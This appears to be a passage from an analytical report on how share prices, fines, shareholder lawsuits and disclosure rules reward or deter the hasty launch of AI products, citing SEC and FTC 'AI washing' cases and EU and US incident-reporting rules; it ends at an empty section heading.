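The most famous share price fall after an AI mistake had little to do with harm. In February 2023, Google posted an ad in which its new chatbot, Bard, wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Shares in Google's parent, Alphabet, fell by as much as 9% on February 8, and the company lost $100 billion in market value, according to *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad* (Coulter and Bensinger, 2023).

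Bard's mistake about astronomy injured nobody and cost almost nothing to correct. Investors seem to have feared mainly that Google was losing to Microsoft, which had just released a search engine built on ChatGPT's technology. Microsoft's shares rose by about 3%, whereas they should have fallen if investors had concluded that chatbots in general were too unreliable to sell. Google also held an event on the day its shares fell and didn't explain how or when it would add Bard to its main search engine, so an event study can't separate the effect of the error from that of the disappointing presentation.

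This created mixed incentives. Bove's *A robot's $100 billion error* (2023) reports that Google responded to the mistake by stressing "the importance of a rigorous testing process" and starting a program of outside testers. But if investors were punishing Google for being behind, the obvious remedy was to launch sooner. One analyst told Coulter and Bensinger that Google had made the mistake because it was rushing to catch up. If investors punish both slowness and embarrassing errors, companies may check their demonstrations carefully but shorten the tests that outsiders don't see.

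### Fines and reputations

Economists separate two reasons why a company loses value after misconduct. It will have to pay fines, damages and repair costs, and it may lose business because people no longer trust it. They estimate the second part, the reputational penalty, by subtraction:

$$\text{Reputational penalty} = \text{fall in market value} - \text{legal and repair costs}$$

If a company loses $80 million of market value after a chemical spill, and pays a $20 million fine and $60 million to clean up, its reputational penalty is zero.

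Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found roughly this result for pollution. They measured two-day abnormal returns around the first press report of 478 violations from 1980 to 2000, according to Mirova's *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*. Share prices fell by an average of 1.69% when the first report was of an allegation and 1.58% when it was of a formal charge. These losses were about as large as the legal penalties. The researchers had penalty figures for only 148 cases, but Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, confirmed the result and, in more recent data, found smaller falls and again no significant reputational penalty.

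Companies that cheat their customers or investors usually lose much more than the legal costs. Part of the fall in share price after an accounting fraud only corrects for the inflation caused by the false accounts, but researchers find that the rest is still well above the fines. This is probably because the people who were cheated can retaliate. Investors demand a lower price for the company's next shares, and customers go to competitors. People who live downwind of a polluting factory may never have bought anything from it, so they may have no such way to retaliate.

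For pollution, then, a company's market value falls by little more than the cost the law imposes. If the law makes the company pay for a tenth of the damage, investors will lower its market value by about that amount.

### Customers, patients and pedestrians

The same reasoning gives different answers for different AI failures.

| Who is harmed | Can they stop buying? | What the company stands to lose |
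|---|---|---|
| A hospital whose diagnostic tool gives wrong answers | Yes, once it notices | Future sales and legal costs |
| A driver whose own car crashes | Other buyers can | Some future sales and legal costs |
| A patient whom the hospital's tool misdiagnoses | Only the hospital can | Legal costs, and sales if the hospital traces the error |
| A pedestrian | No | Mostly legal costs and permits |
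| The public, through disinformation | No | Little, unless a regulator acts |

Cruise isn't an exception, because most of the damage to it came from losing its California permit rather than from passengers refusing to ride. The categories do have exceptions, since customers sometimes punish a company for hurting strangers, and a hospital has its own legal reasons to protect its patients.

Companies' own risk disclosures fit the pattern. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents with the filings of the companies involved, which must describe risks that matter to investors. The companies disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. Because the study measured disclosures rather than costs, some harms to society may have cost the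 companies a lot without appearing in the filings, but the simpler explanation is that they cost little.

Bad publicity leads some companies to withdraw a system. *RealHarm* (2025) reviewed failures of language model applications and found that almost 90% of incidents damaged the reputation of the company using the system. About a fifth of those had severe consequences, and the company often took the system offline. The review draws on publicly known failures, though, which are likely to damage a reputation almost by definition.

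### Failures that come out late

Investors can punish companies only for the AI failures they know about, and companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the matched incidents. In *Mapping the unknown*, Alfi and Cone (2026) argue that nobody knows what AI incidents cost because nobody tracks them consistently.

On May 7, 2016, a driver using Tesla's Autopilot died in a crash. Eleven days later, before the public knew of the death, Tesla and Elon Musk together sold more than $2 billion of shares at $215 each, about a quarter of them Musk's, as Fortune (2016) reported. After the death became public at the end of June, the shares fell as much as 2.8%, from $212 to $206, and recovered the same day.

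Musk argued that the share price's recovery proved the death wasn't material to investors, but Tesla had warned in a filing that May that even one fatal Autopilot crash would be material (Fortune (2016)). Because the price recovered, people who bought in May lost little by not knowing about the death, so the case is poor evidence that anyone profited from the delay in disclosing it. It does show that a customer's death can affect a share price for no more than a few hours. Tesla said the death was the first in 130 million miles of Autopilot driving, compared with one every 94 million miles for all US vehicles, and one analyst called it more of a "headline risk" than a real one (Fortune (2016)). Investors may have judged, correctly, that other customers would keep buying.

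Long delays weaken deterrence most for managers who leave. More than six years passed between the 2019 Autopilot crash in Key Largo and the jury's verdict against Tesla. An executive who sold their shares in 2021 would have lost nothing when the verdict came. Investors who bought in the meantime may sue, but a settlement would compensate them rather than the people the system injured.

Many developers also have no share price to fall. Of the 9,001 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues collected, 75% involved no company registered with the SEC. OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

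### How large a fall would be enough?

The falls are much larger than the gains from announcing AI adoption. The British study by Kurter and Bhatti and the chatbot study found average gains of only 0.1% to 0.2%, while shares fell by about 1.6% after pollution charges and 2.1% around the GDPR fines. But a company gets the gain when it makes the announcement and suffers the fall only if the system fails. In the earlier example of a medical AI system, launching early made a failure 8 percentage points more likely, so the added risk of a 2.1% fall would lower the expected share price by only 0.17%.

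The same example shows how large the fall would have to be. The early launch earned an extra $10 million and briefly added $20 million to the company's market value, which is taken here to be $10 billion. Suppose the manager sells a fraction *w* of his or her shares at the higher price and keeps the rest. If a failure would cut the company's value by *F* million dollars, including lost sales, waiting is better for the manager when

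$$F > \frac{20w + 10(1-w)}{0.08\,(1-w)}$$

| Fraction sold early | Fall needed | Fall needed if only half of failures come to light |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3% | 2.5% |
| 0.2 | 1.9% | 3.8% |
| 0.4 | 2.9% | 5.8% |
| 0.6 | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| 0.8 | 11.3% | 22.5% |

A fall of 1.7%, as in the pollution cases, would deter only managers who sell less than about 15% of their shares early. Losing customers can deepen the fall enough to deter others. If the law makes the company pay $180 million of the $300 million in harm, the share price falls 1.8%, and a manager who sells 40% of their shares early still launches early. If hospitals also cancel contracts worth $150 million in profit, the price falls 3.3%, and the same manager waits.

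All these thresholds depend on how much the share price rises when a company announces AI adoption. If it doesn't rise, which is close to the average in the larger studies, a 1.3% fall after a failure is enough to deter any manager who keeps some shares, as long as failures come to light. The threat of a fall is therefore a credible deterrent for faults that paying customers notice quickly, especially at a small company that depends on one product. It is a weak deterrent for harm to pedestrians and for errors that nobody traces back to the software.

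The deterrent is weakest for rare disasters. Suppose the early launch added only half a percentage point to the chance of failure, but the failure would do $4.8 billion of harm, so the expected harm was the same as before. The company would have to lose 47% of its value to deter a manager who sells 40% of their shares early. To deter one who sells 80%, it would have to lose $18 billion, which is more than it is worth.

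## What have regulators and courts punished as AI washing?

Most AI washing cases so far concern companies that lied to investors by claiming AI they didn't have, crediting software with work that people did, or inventing customers and revenue. Only a few concern products that could injure someone. The SEC has fined companies very little for AI washing, but a court has sent one chief executive to prison, and other founders and executives face criminal charges.

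### What makes a claim unlawful

US law treats claims to investors and claims to customers differently. Under Rule 10b-5, the SEC's main fraud rule, a claim about AI is unlawful if it is false or misleading, it is material to investors, and the company knew it was false or misleading or recklessly ignored the signs. An omission can make a true statement misleading. For example, a company misleads investors if it says "our AI takes customers' orders" but leaves out that staff have to correct most of them.

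A company's state of mind is often the hardest part of a case to prove, and some laws don't require proof of it. People who buy newly issued shares can sue under Section 11 of the Securities Act over a false statement in the offering documents, even if the company made it by mistake. When a claim misleads customers, the FTC and state attorneys general can generally act without proving that the company knew it was false.

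Courts also reject lawsuits over "puffery", the legal term for statements too vague to be false. Daily Journal describes a suit in which the court treated a company's wish to "get as close to perfection as possible" as puffery. The court dismissed the suit but held that investors could in principle challenge the company's statement that safety "bears out in the statistics". So a company takes less legal risk by saying it cares about safety than by publishing an error rate, although the error rate is far more useful to outsiders.

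Companies have some leeway in their risk warnings too. In May 2026 a federal appeals court ruled for the clothing retailer Gap, whose investors had argued that a warning about a risk is misleading whenever the risk has already come true. The court said that whether such a warning is misleading depends on the context and on how common the risk is in the industry, according to Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026). A company that warns that its AI "may make errors" could probably rely on this ruling, but less easily if it already knew of a specific dangerous fault.

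### AI that didn't exist

The SEC brought its first AI washing cases in March 2024, against two investment advisers. According to the SEC (2024), Delphia claimed for several years that it used machine learning on its clients' data to predict which companies were "about to make it big", but it had no such capability. Global Predictions falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000. Neither firm admitted or denied the findings.

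Other companies had some AI but relied on people to do its work. Presto Automation sold restaurants an AI voice system for taking orders. State of AI reports that Presto failed to tell investors that another company had developed and owned the AI, or that people had to step in far more often than Presto's statements suggested. Presto settled with the SEC in January 2025 and paid no fine.

The most extreme allegations concern Nate, a shopping app that supposedly used AI to complete purchases on any retail website. Its founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $40 million, partly by telling investors that the app worked "without human intervention". Prosecutors allege that the automation rate was "effectively zero" and that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand (the Department of Justice's *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*).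 Saniger allegedly restricted access to the dashboard that showed the automation rate and told employees the figures were a trade secret.

*The First Real Test*, a survey of these cases by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reports that the contractors also allegedly handled investors' orders first so that the app would seem to work smoothly. Saniger has pleaded not guilty. The survey describes the case as the first of its kind to head toward trial instead of a settlement, so it could show how far the law on AI washing reaches.

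### Invented customers, revenue and test results

Kubient, an advertising technology company, lied about testing KAI, its software that was supposed to detect fake views of online ads. Quinn Emanuel reports that Kubient's share offering documents credited KAI with preventing about 300% more fraud than competing products, although the SEC says the company had analyzed "no actual data". The former chief executive pleaded guilty in a related criminal case and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison. If KAI had failed, advertisers would have lost money, but nobody would have been injured.

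In other cases AI was mainly part of the sales pitch. In November 2024 prosecutors charged Joanna Smith-Griffin, the founder of the school chatbot company AllHere, with fraud and identity theft. They allege that Smith-Griffin inflated the company's financial results to raise millions of dollars (Department of Justice, *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors*, 2024). The charges concern AllHere's finances, not how well its chatbot worked.

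The largest prosecution of 2026, over iLearningEngines, is similar. The company sold AI-driven training software and reported revenue of about $421 million for 2023. Prosecutors allege that at least 90% of that revenue came from sham customers, and that the company's former chief executive and finance chief "exploited investor excitement over the AI boom". But Debevoise's *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026) points out that the alleged conduct was conventional accounting fraud and did not concern AI.

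Some of the SEC's 2026 cases have even less to do with AI companies. In the fall it sued two shell companies over a fake AI platform for trading cryptocurrency. They allegedly took $12.5 million from more than 300 people, partly by impersonating advisers at well-known financial firms (Romero, 2026, *Fake signals, frozen accounts*). Punishing such scams protects savers but doesn't affect when legitimate companies launch AI systems.

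### Overstated accuracy

The case that most directly concerned patient safety involved Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarizes hospital patients' records for doctors and nurses. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, implying that its software almost never invented something dangerous. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine, but agreed to explain how it calculates any accuracy figures it advertises and to warn customers about harmful uses of its products.

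A hospital could hardly have checked the figure itself. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 100,000 summaries had a severe error, it would have had to review about 300,000 without finding one. At five minutes each, that would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work for one person.

The FTC has brought cases over other unsupported claims. In 2024 it accused DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer", of never testing whether it worked as well as a human lawyer, and DoNotPay paid $193,000. The same year it accused IntelliVision of claiming without evidence that its facial recognition software had no racial or gender bias. Its case against Evolv, a weapons scanner company, also concerned unsupported claims.

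These cases come closer than the SEC's to punishing a lack of testing, because the FTC expects a company to have evidence for a factual claim before advertising it. But the rule applies only to claims a company makes, so a developer that promises nothing about accuracy doesn't need a study of it.

### The SEC's priorities in 2026

The SEC's total enforcement actions fell from 583 in fiscal 2024 to 348 in fiscal 2026, which ended in September, and its civil penalties fell from $2.1 billion to $343 million, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). The agency's leaders say they don't measure success by these totals and that they want enforcement staff to do more.

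David Woodcock, the SEC's enforcement director since May, said on October 30 that the agency was examining what AI companies tell investors. He told Reuters that if companies don't disclose material risks accurately, "then enforcement will be present" (Prentice (2026), in *US SEC’s top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*). Investors were worried about a possible AI bubble and about circular deals, in which AI companies fund one another's purchases. EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026) notes that the Reuters report named no company, filing or deal under examination.

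Woodcock said investors should "know what they're getting into". The SEC's job is to protect investors, so an unsafe launch concerns it mainly when the company misleads them about a danger large enough to affect the value of their shares.

### Shareholder lawsuits

Investors can also sue a company as a group in a securities class action. Cornerstone Research counted seven such suits over AI in 2023, 15 in 2024, 16 in 2025 and 15 in the first half of 2026. CRA's *AI-related securities litigation* (2026) used a broader definition and found 87 from 2021 to March 2026.

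In 67 of the 87 suits in CRA's count, investors said the company had misled them about demand for its AI products or its ability to make money from them. Only 37 alleged AI washing in the narrower sense of exaggerating what the AI can do. Many suits made both allegations.

Investors can sue within days of a claim. Richtech Robotics announced a partnership with Microsoft on January 27, 2026. Two days later, an article reported that Microsoft denied the partnership, and investors sued on February 2.

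Few of the suits have produced much money. *Trends in AI-Related Securities Class Actions Through 2025* (Shah, Riper and Nasta, 2026) counts 51 AI suits filed from 2020 to 2025, eight of which had settled by the end of January 2026. The median settlement was $4.1 million, compared with nearly $13 million for securities class actions in general. Many of the AI suits are recent, and the larger ones may take longer to settle.

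Lawyers disagree about whether AI suits are more likely than others to survive a motion to dismiss. Alston & Bird examined nine rulings on such motions in AI suits filed from 2023 to mid-2025 and found the suits no more likely than average to survive. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Related Securities Suits Will Surge With Market Enthusiasm* says that courts dismiss AI suits less often than others and that more of them settle. The samples are small, and partial dismissals complicate the comparison. Judges dismissed at least some claims in all nine rulings Alston & Bird examined, but a suit can continue if any claims remain, as the one over Cruise's robotaxis did.

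Evidence from inside the company can help a suit go forward. A Connecticut court let investors proceed against a health data company after former employees said the platform it had described never existed (Dechert's *Securities and Derivative Litigation*). But suits rarely reach a jury. Only three securities class actions ended in a verdict in the first half of 2026, and none was about AI. A settlement doesn't establish that the company's claims were false.

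### How many cases concerned safety?

Among the 11 companies below, only Pieces and Evolv clearly sold something whose failure could physically injure people.

| Company | What was allegedly false | Result | Could a failure injure someone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, Global Predictions | Use of AI in investing | $400,000 in fines | No |
| Presto | Who owned the AI, and how much human help it needed | No fine | No |
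| Nate | Automation of purchases | Founder pleaded not guilty | No |
| Kubient | Test results | Prison for former chief executive | No |
| AllHere | Finances | Founder charged | No |
| iLearningEngines | Customers and revenue | Two executives charged | No |
| DoNotPay | Quality of legal help | $193,000 | Unlikely |
| IntelliVision | Bias in facial recognition | No fine | Possibly, if police relied on it |
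| Pieces | Accuracy of medical summaries | No fine | Yes |
| Evolv | Detection of weapons | Some schools could cancel contracts | Yes |

Safety is also a minority concern in the shareholder suits. Shah and colleagues classed six of the 51 suits they studied as concerning algorithm failures. The six include suits against Tesla and Evolv, but also one against Upstart, whose AI allegedly mispriced loans. In CRA's larger sample, 25 of the 87 suits alleged that a company hid its AI's limitations or failures, and seven concerned validation. Many of those failures presumably cost money but endangered no one. Cornerstone Research classes only four of the 72 AI suits filed since 2020 as concerning self-driving vehicles, and none of the four was filed in 2026.

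The largest of the eight settlements did involve safety. TuSimple, which developed self-driving trucks, agreed to pay $189 million, or 72% of the total. Its investors alleged, among other things, that it had overstated its commitment to safety and rushed its testing to beat competitors to market. This is the closest shareholder litigation has come to penalizing a company for moving too fast, but the settlement didn't establish that the allegations were true, and the money went to investors.

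Older technology cases show that securities law can apply to claims about dangerous products. Quinn Emanuel reports that the SEC accused Theranos of raising more than $700 million on false claims about its blood analyzer, and accused the former head of Stimwave of misleading investors about an implant that had a non-functioning piece of plastic as a component. In those cases, as in the AI cases, the offense was what the company or its head said. A company that launched an untested medical system and described it accurately would not have broken the rules on false claims, though it might have broken others.

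### Are the penalties large enough?

The SEC's fines for AI washing are far too small to deter a large company. The $400,000 that Delphia and Global Predictions paid together was about one five-thousandth of the civil penalties the SEC obtained that fiscal year. Li's poster implied that talking about AI before a $500 million share offering might raise an extra $7 million, which is 31 times what Delphia paid. But a bigger company could expect a bigger fine. The truck maker Nikola agreed to pay $125 million in 2021 after its founder misled investors about its technology.

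Shareholder suits add little to the expected cost. Milev and Flores report in *AI and Securities Class Action Litigation* that about 76% of S&P 500 companies, or 380, mentioned AI in their 2025 annual reports. Even if all 16 suits that year had been against those companies, each company's chance of being sued would have been about 4%. The expected cost would then be about $170,000 at the median settlement of $4.1 million, or $1.4 million at the average of $33 million, which is driven mostly by TuSimple's settlement. By comparison, Li estimated the short-run gain from AI talk at $20 to $25 million for a company worth $10 billion.

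A company that lies is more likely to be sued than one that tells the truth, so these figures understate the risk of lying. But even at the average settlement, the chance of having to pay would need to be about 60% to cancel a $20 million gain. Insurance also often covers much of a settlement.

When a company pays a fine or settlement, the cost falls on its remaining shareholders, while those who sold at the inflated price keep their gains. Penalizing individuals avoids this problem, and according to WilmerHale, two-thirds of the SEC's standalone actions in fiscal 2026 charged individuals. A founder who invents customers faces a serious threat of prison, but a chief executive who only exaggerates an AI project risks little.

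### Making a false claim true

Stricter punishment could backfire if it leads companies to launch sooner. Suppose a company has told investors that its medical AI is already in use, when it needs nine more months of testing. The company can correct the claim, say nothing and finish the tests, or launch immediately and hope that nobody notices the claim was false. Launching after making the claim is no legal defense, because the claim was false when the company made it. But shareholders usually sue after a share price has fallen, and a launch may prevent the fall.

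The earlier example of a medical AI system shows how this could happen. The manager put a weight of 0.4 on today's share price and 0.6 on long-run value, and an early launch cost the company $4.4 million in the long run if the company bore 60% of the harm. Assume that the false claim has already added $20 million to the company's market value, that correcting it would remove that gain, and that an early launch would prevent the false claim from being discovered. If saying nothing carries an expected penalty of *P* million dollars, the options cost the manager the following.

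| Choice | Cost to the manager | If *P* is 1 | If *P* is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the claim and finish testing | 0.4 × 20 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Say nothing and finish testing | 0.6 × *P* | 0.6 | 6.0 |
| Launch now | 0.6 × 4.4 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

With an expected penalty of $1 million, the manager says nothing and finishes the tests, so investors are still deceived but patients are safe. Once the expected penalty exceeds $4.4 million, the manager launches early. Raising it further doesn't help, because launching is still cheaper than correcting the claim. The manager would correct the claim only if the company bore more than 97% of the harm from an early launch and the expected penalty for staying silent exceeded $13.3 million.

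Lighter treatment for companies that come forward would help. According to WilmerHale, the SEC's settlements in fiscal 2026 gave meaningful credit for self-reporting. That lowers the legal cost of correcting a claim but doesn't reduce the fall in the share price.

A company could also make its claim true by removing the people who help its system. Presto's offense was hiding how often people stepped in, and it could have satisfied the SEC by disclosing this. Without human help, a restaurant's ordering system gets some orders wrong. But Cruise was sued for saying that its cars drove with "the human out of the loop", and a robotaxi company that cut back its human help to make such a claim true could endanger people.

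So far, only theoretical work supports the idea that enforcement hastens launches. None of the cases above involves a company that launched early to make a false claim true. Nate allegedly hid its workers and later built simple bots, but that was before the SEC's first AI washing case. Companies in Li's data didn't hurry to hire the staff their AI talk implied, but the data end only months after that case.

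Researchers could test the worry that enforcement hastens launches by comparing companies that talked a lot about AI but employed few AI staff before March 2024 with companies whose staffing matched their talk. If the worry is justified, the first group should have shortened its testing more after that date.

### Saying less about AI

Enforcement hasn't stopped companies from talking about AI. Milev and Flores report that 76% of S&P 500 companies mentioned AI in their 2025 annual reports, up from 28% in 2021. The increase doesn't rule out a small chilling effect, because some of the mentions are warnings about risk and companies might have mentioned AI even more without the threat of punishment.

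Companies may instead have become vaguer. Karasan found that, from 2023 on, a smaller share of AI passages described systems already in use. Lawyers could have caused this by removing claims that a court could test, but enforcement is probably not the main cause. That period began more than a year before the SEC's first case, and the release of ChatGPT led many companies to write about AI before they were using it.

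Vague claims would be most harmful where companies now publish test results voluntarily. The Texas settlement requires Pieces to explain any accuracy figure it advertises, but Pieces can comply by advertising none.

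## Which disclosure rules would reward testing rather than speed?

To reward testing, a rule would have to make companies publish, by launch, which tests a system has passed. Few of the rules in force in December 2026 do this. US rules on what companies tell investors mostly concern whether claims about AI are true, and most safety reporting starts after something has gone wrong. The FDA's public summaries of medical devices and California's law on the most advanced AI models come closest, though both leave companies a lot of freedom over what to test.

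### If investors could see the tests

In the earlier example of a medical AI system, launching early briefly added $20 million to the company's market value because investors couldn't see that it had skipped nine months of testing. The manager, who put a weight of 0.4 on today's share price, waited only if the company had to bear at least 97% of the harm. Now suppose the company must state at launch which tests it has finished, and that this halves the price gain. Launching early then pays the manager if

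$$0.4 \times 10 + 0.6\,(10 - 24s) > 0$$

which is true only when *s*, the share of the harm the company bears, is below 69%. The more the disclosure reduces the price gain, the lower the limit.

| Change in market value after an untested launch | Manager waits if the company bears at least |
|---|---|
| +$20 million | 97% of the harm |
| +$15 million | 83% |
| +$10 million | 69% |
| +$5 million | 56% |
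| None | 42% |
| −$10 million | 14% |

If the company bears 60% of the harm, halving the gain isn't enough, because the manager would wait only if the gain fell below $6.6 million. If the company bears less than 42%, the manager wouldn't wait even if the gain were removed, because launching early is then profitable in the long run too.

Investors who care only about profit may not mind much that a company skipped its tests, because they would count only the part of the extra expected harm that the company will pay for. If the company bears 10% of $24 million in extra expected harm, they would subtract $2.4 million from the $10 million that the early launch earns, and the share price would still rise. Disclosure to investors therefore works best alongside liability, or where hospitals also read the test results and refuse to buy an untested system.

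Published test results would help careful companies, because investors would no longer have to assume, as they do in Stein's model, that every company sacrifices long-term value for short-term gains.

### Claims and safety

Some disclosure rules police what companies say about AI, while others make them reveal how safe it is.

| Rule or proposal | Who discloses to whom | When | In force in December 2026? | Aimed at |
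|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC reporting rules | Listed companies to investors | Regular reports and share offerings | Yes | Claims |
| AI recommendation to the SEC | Listed companies to investors | Regular reports | No | Claims |
| Optional half-yearly reports | Listed companies to investors | Every six months instead of every quarter | No, proposed in May 2026 | Cost and short-termism |
| US crash reports | Makers and operators of automated vehicles to NHTSA | Within five days of a serious crash | Yes | Safety |
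| FDA device summaries | Manufacturers to the public, through the FDA | After clearance | Yes | Safety |
| EU serious-incident reports | Providers of high-risk AI to national authorities | Within 15 days, sooner for deaths | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Safety |
| California's law on advanced models | Large developers to the public and the state | At launch and after incidents | Yes, since January 2026 | Both |
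| New York's law on advanced models | Large developers to the public and the state | Within 72 hours of an incident | From January 1, 2027 | Safety |

### What companies must tell investors

A listed US company must answer the specific questions in the SEC's forms, on subjects such as its business, lawsuits and main risks, and it must not mislead investors, but it doesn't have to publish everything they would like to know. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can't sue under Rule 10b-5 over pure silence. A company that launches an untested system is therefore usually safe from such a suit if it never mentions tests, though investors could sue if it falsely called the system "clinically proven".

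In June 2024, SEC staff set out how these duties apply to AI. According to EconoTimes, they would check whether a company described its own risks rather than generic ones, explained its current and planned uses of AI, and had a reasonable basis for its claims about AI's prospects. The statement created no new obligations. According to Intelligize's *SEC's AI Stance Holds Steady Under New Leadership*, Erik Gerding, who then led the division that reviews company filings, cited the growing number of annual reports that mentioned AI.

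Even a company that follows this advice can often leave unfinished tests out of its disclosures, because courts judge whether a possible event is material by considering both its likelihood and its size. In the launch example, a 10% chance of a failure that causes $300 million of harm would cost the company at most $30 million on average, or 0.3% of its value if it is worth $10 billion. Its lawyers could reasonably call that immaterial. For a company worth $200 million, the same risk would be 15% of its value and plainly material. So investor disclosure is weakest at the largest companies, whose systems may reach the most patients.

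The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, which advises the agency but can't make rules, recommended more disclosure about AI on December 4, 2025. It cited a "lack of consistency" in what companies disclose now (Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025)). Under the recommendation, companies would have to define what they mean by AI, disclose how their boards oversee it, if at all, and report separately on its material effects on internal operations and on consumers. Members voted 14 to 2 for the recommendation, with two abstentions, according to the SEC's *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025*.

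Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, rejected the proposal the same day, saying that existing rules require companies to report material information about AI (Bloomberg Government's *SEC Chairman Atkins Spurns AI Reporting Push for Companies* (2025)). freewritings.law, a blog on securities law, reports that Commissioner Hester Peirce questioned whether differences between companies' disclosures were a problem. Commissioner Mark Uyeda doubted that companies could separate the effects of AI from those of the rest of their business. The SEC has not turned the recommendation into a rule.

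The recommendation would make it harder for a company to pass off a vague plan as a working system, but it wouldn't require the company to disclose which tests the system passed. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes something closer to a safety rule. Listed companies already have to report a material cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material, and the paper proposes a similar report for AI incidents. In the earlier calculation, the share price fall needed to deter an early launch doubled if only half of failures came to light. Prompt incident reports would bring more failures to light, though only those big enough to matter to investors.

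Strauss and colleagues also propose closing loopholes that benefit private companies. That matters because three-quarters of the AI incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues collected involved no company registered with the SEC.

### Promised launch dates

US law limits the legal risk of announcing a launch date. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects listed companies from shareholder suits over forecasts that turn out wrong, such as "our system will be in hospitals by September", provided the companies identify these statements as forecasts and add meaningful warnings. Even without the warnings, investors have to prove that the company knew its forecast was false. The protection doesn't cover forecasts made in an IPO, cases brought by the SEC, or statements about the present, such as "our system has passed its clinical trial".

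This probably leads managers to announce more dates, which they are then reluctant to miss. But scrapping the protection could make matters worse, because a manager who delayed a launch to fix a fault would risk a lawsuit as well as a fall in the share price.

A narrower change would keep the protection but require the company to list the tests its system still had to pass. Investors would then know from the start that the September date depended on the results, so a delay after a failed test would surprise them less.

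### Fewer reports to investors

In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies report every six months instead of every quarter. One argument for the change is that frequent reports encourage short-termism. If so, reporting less often might give managers more time to test AI systems. The commissioners would have to vote again before the change took effect, according to Accounting Today's *SEC semiannual reporting proposal clears White House review*. It was still a proposal on November 24 (Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026)).

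The SEC acknowledges in *Semiannual Reporting* (2026) that the evidence on reporting frequency is mixed. It cites Kraft and colleagues, who found that investment fell substantially as US companies moved from annual to half-yearly and then quarterly reports between 1950 and 1970. Ernstberger and colleagues found that European companies required to report quarterly did more to make their current results look better, for example by cutting discretionary spending. Managers could cut spending on testing in the same way. But studies in Britain and Singapore found little effect on investment, and none of the research measured testing.

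The change might also do little to relieve the pressure, because companies could keep holding quarterly earnings calls. Atkins (2026), in *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposing Release for Semiannual Reporting*, notes that the proposal doesn't affect how often they hold them. Larger companies already issue a voluntary earnings release alongside about 92% of their quarterly and annual reports. Li and Soto both measured AI talk on the calls rather than in the formal reports.

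If companies reported half-yearly instead of quarterly, investors would lose some of the less flattering information. A quarterly report must describe legal proceedings and material changes in the company's risks, and an outside accountant must review its financial statements. The SEC cites research showing that voluntary earnings releases have a more optimistic tone, and that shares have lower abnormal returns when a company updates its list of risks in a quarterly report. A company could promote its AI on every earnings call while updating its formal list of risks half as often.

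Investor groups mostly dislike the SEC's proposal to replace quarterly reporting. The Council of Institutional Investors' *Comment Letter on the SEC's Proposal to Replace Quarterly Reporting* (2026) opposes it on behalf of funds and other investors with about $5.2 trillion in assets. *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* (Almazora, 2026) reports that groups representing advisers and analysts warn of wider information gaps and higher costs.

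Two other SEC proposals could reduce what outsiders learn about managers' incentives. One, from November 2026, would focus pay disclosure mainly on the chief executive and finance chief (Morrison Foerster, *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms*, 2026). That might make it harder for investors to learn whether, for example, the head of a self-driving unit earned a bonus for launching on time. The other would rescind the rule that lets shareholders put proposals to a vote at company meetings (SEC, 2026). Shareholders have used that rule to ask technology companies for reports on AI risks. Neither proposal was in force in December 2026.

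### Crashes and serious incidents

Since 2021, NHTSA has required makers and operators of automated vehicles to report crashes. The rule also covers driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot. Companies have five days to report a crash if the system was on within 30 seconds of it and someone died, went to hospital, or was hit while walking or cycling. Before June 2025, they had one day. NHTSA publishes the data, but companies can ask it to keep some details confidential, and Tesla has withheld its descriptions of crashes.

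The reports omit each company's mileage, so they can't by themselves show which cars are safest. A company that drives ten times as far as a rival will report more crashes even if its cars crash half as often per mile. Requiring companies to report monthly mileage, divided into city streets and highways, would fix much of this problem at little cost.

Crash reports help investors and the public only if they are honest. Cruise received a criminal fine for submitting a false report to NHTSA that didn't mention that its car had dragged the pedestrian. The fine was small, but regulators could punish Cruise for concealing what happened without having to prove that its cars were unsafe.

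Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk AI will have to report deaths, serious injuries and certain other serious incidents to national authorities. They will usually have 15 days after learning of an incident, but only ten for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring and policing, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028, for AI built into products such as toys and lifts. Since August 2025, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

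These European reports go to officials, not investors, so they would affect a share price only if an authority took action or the reports became public. They could still improve safety directly, since an authority that sees the same fault in three countries can order a correction. But incident reports of any kind come too late to show investors on launch day that a company skipped its tests.

### Publishing tests at launch

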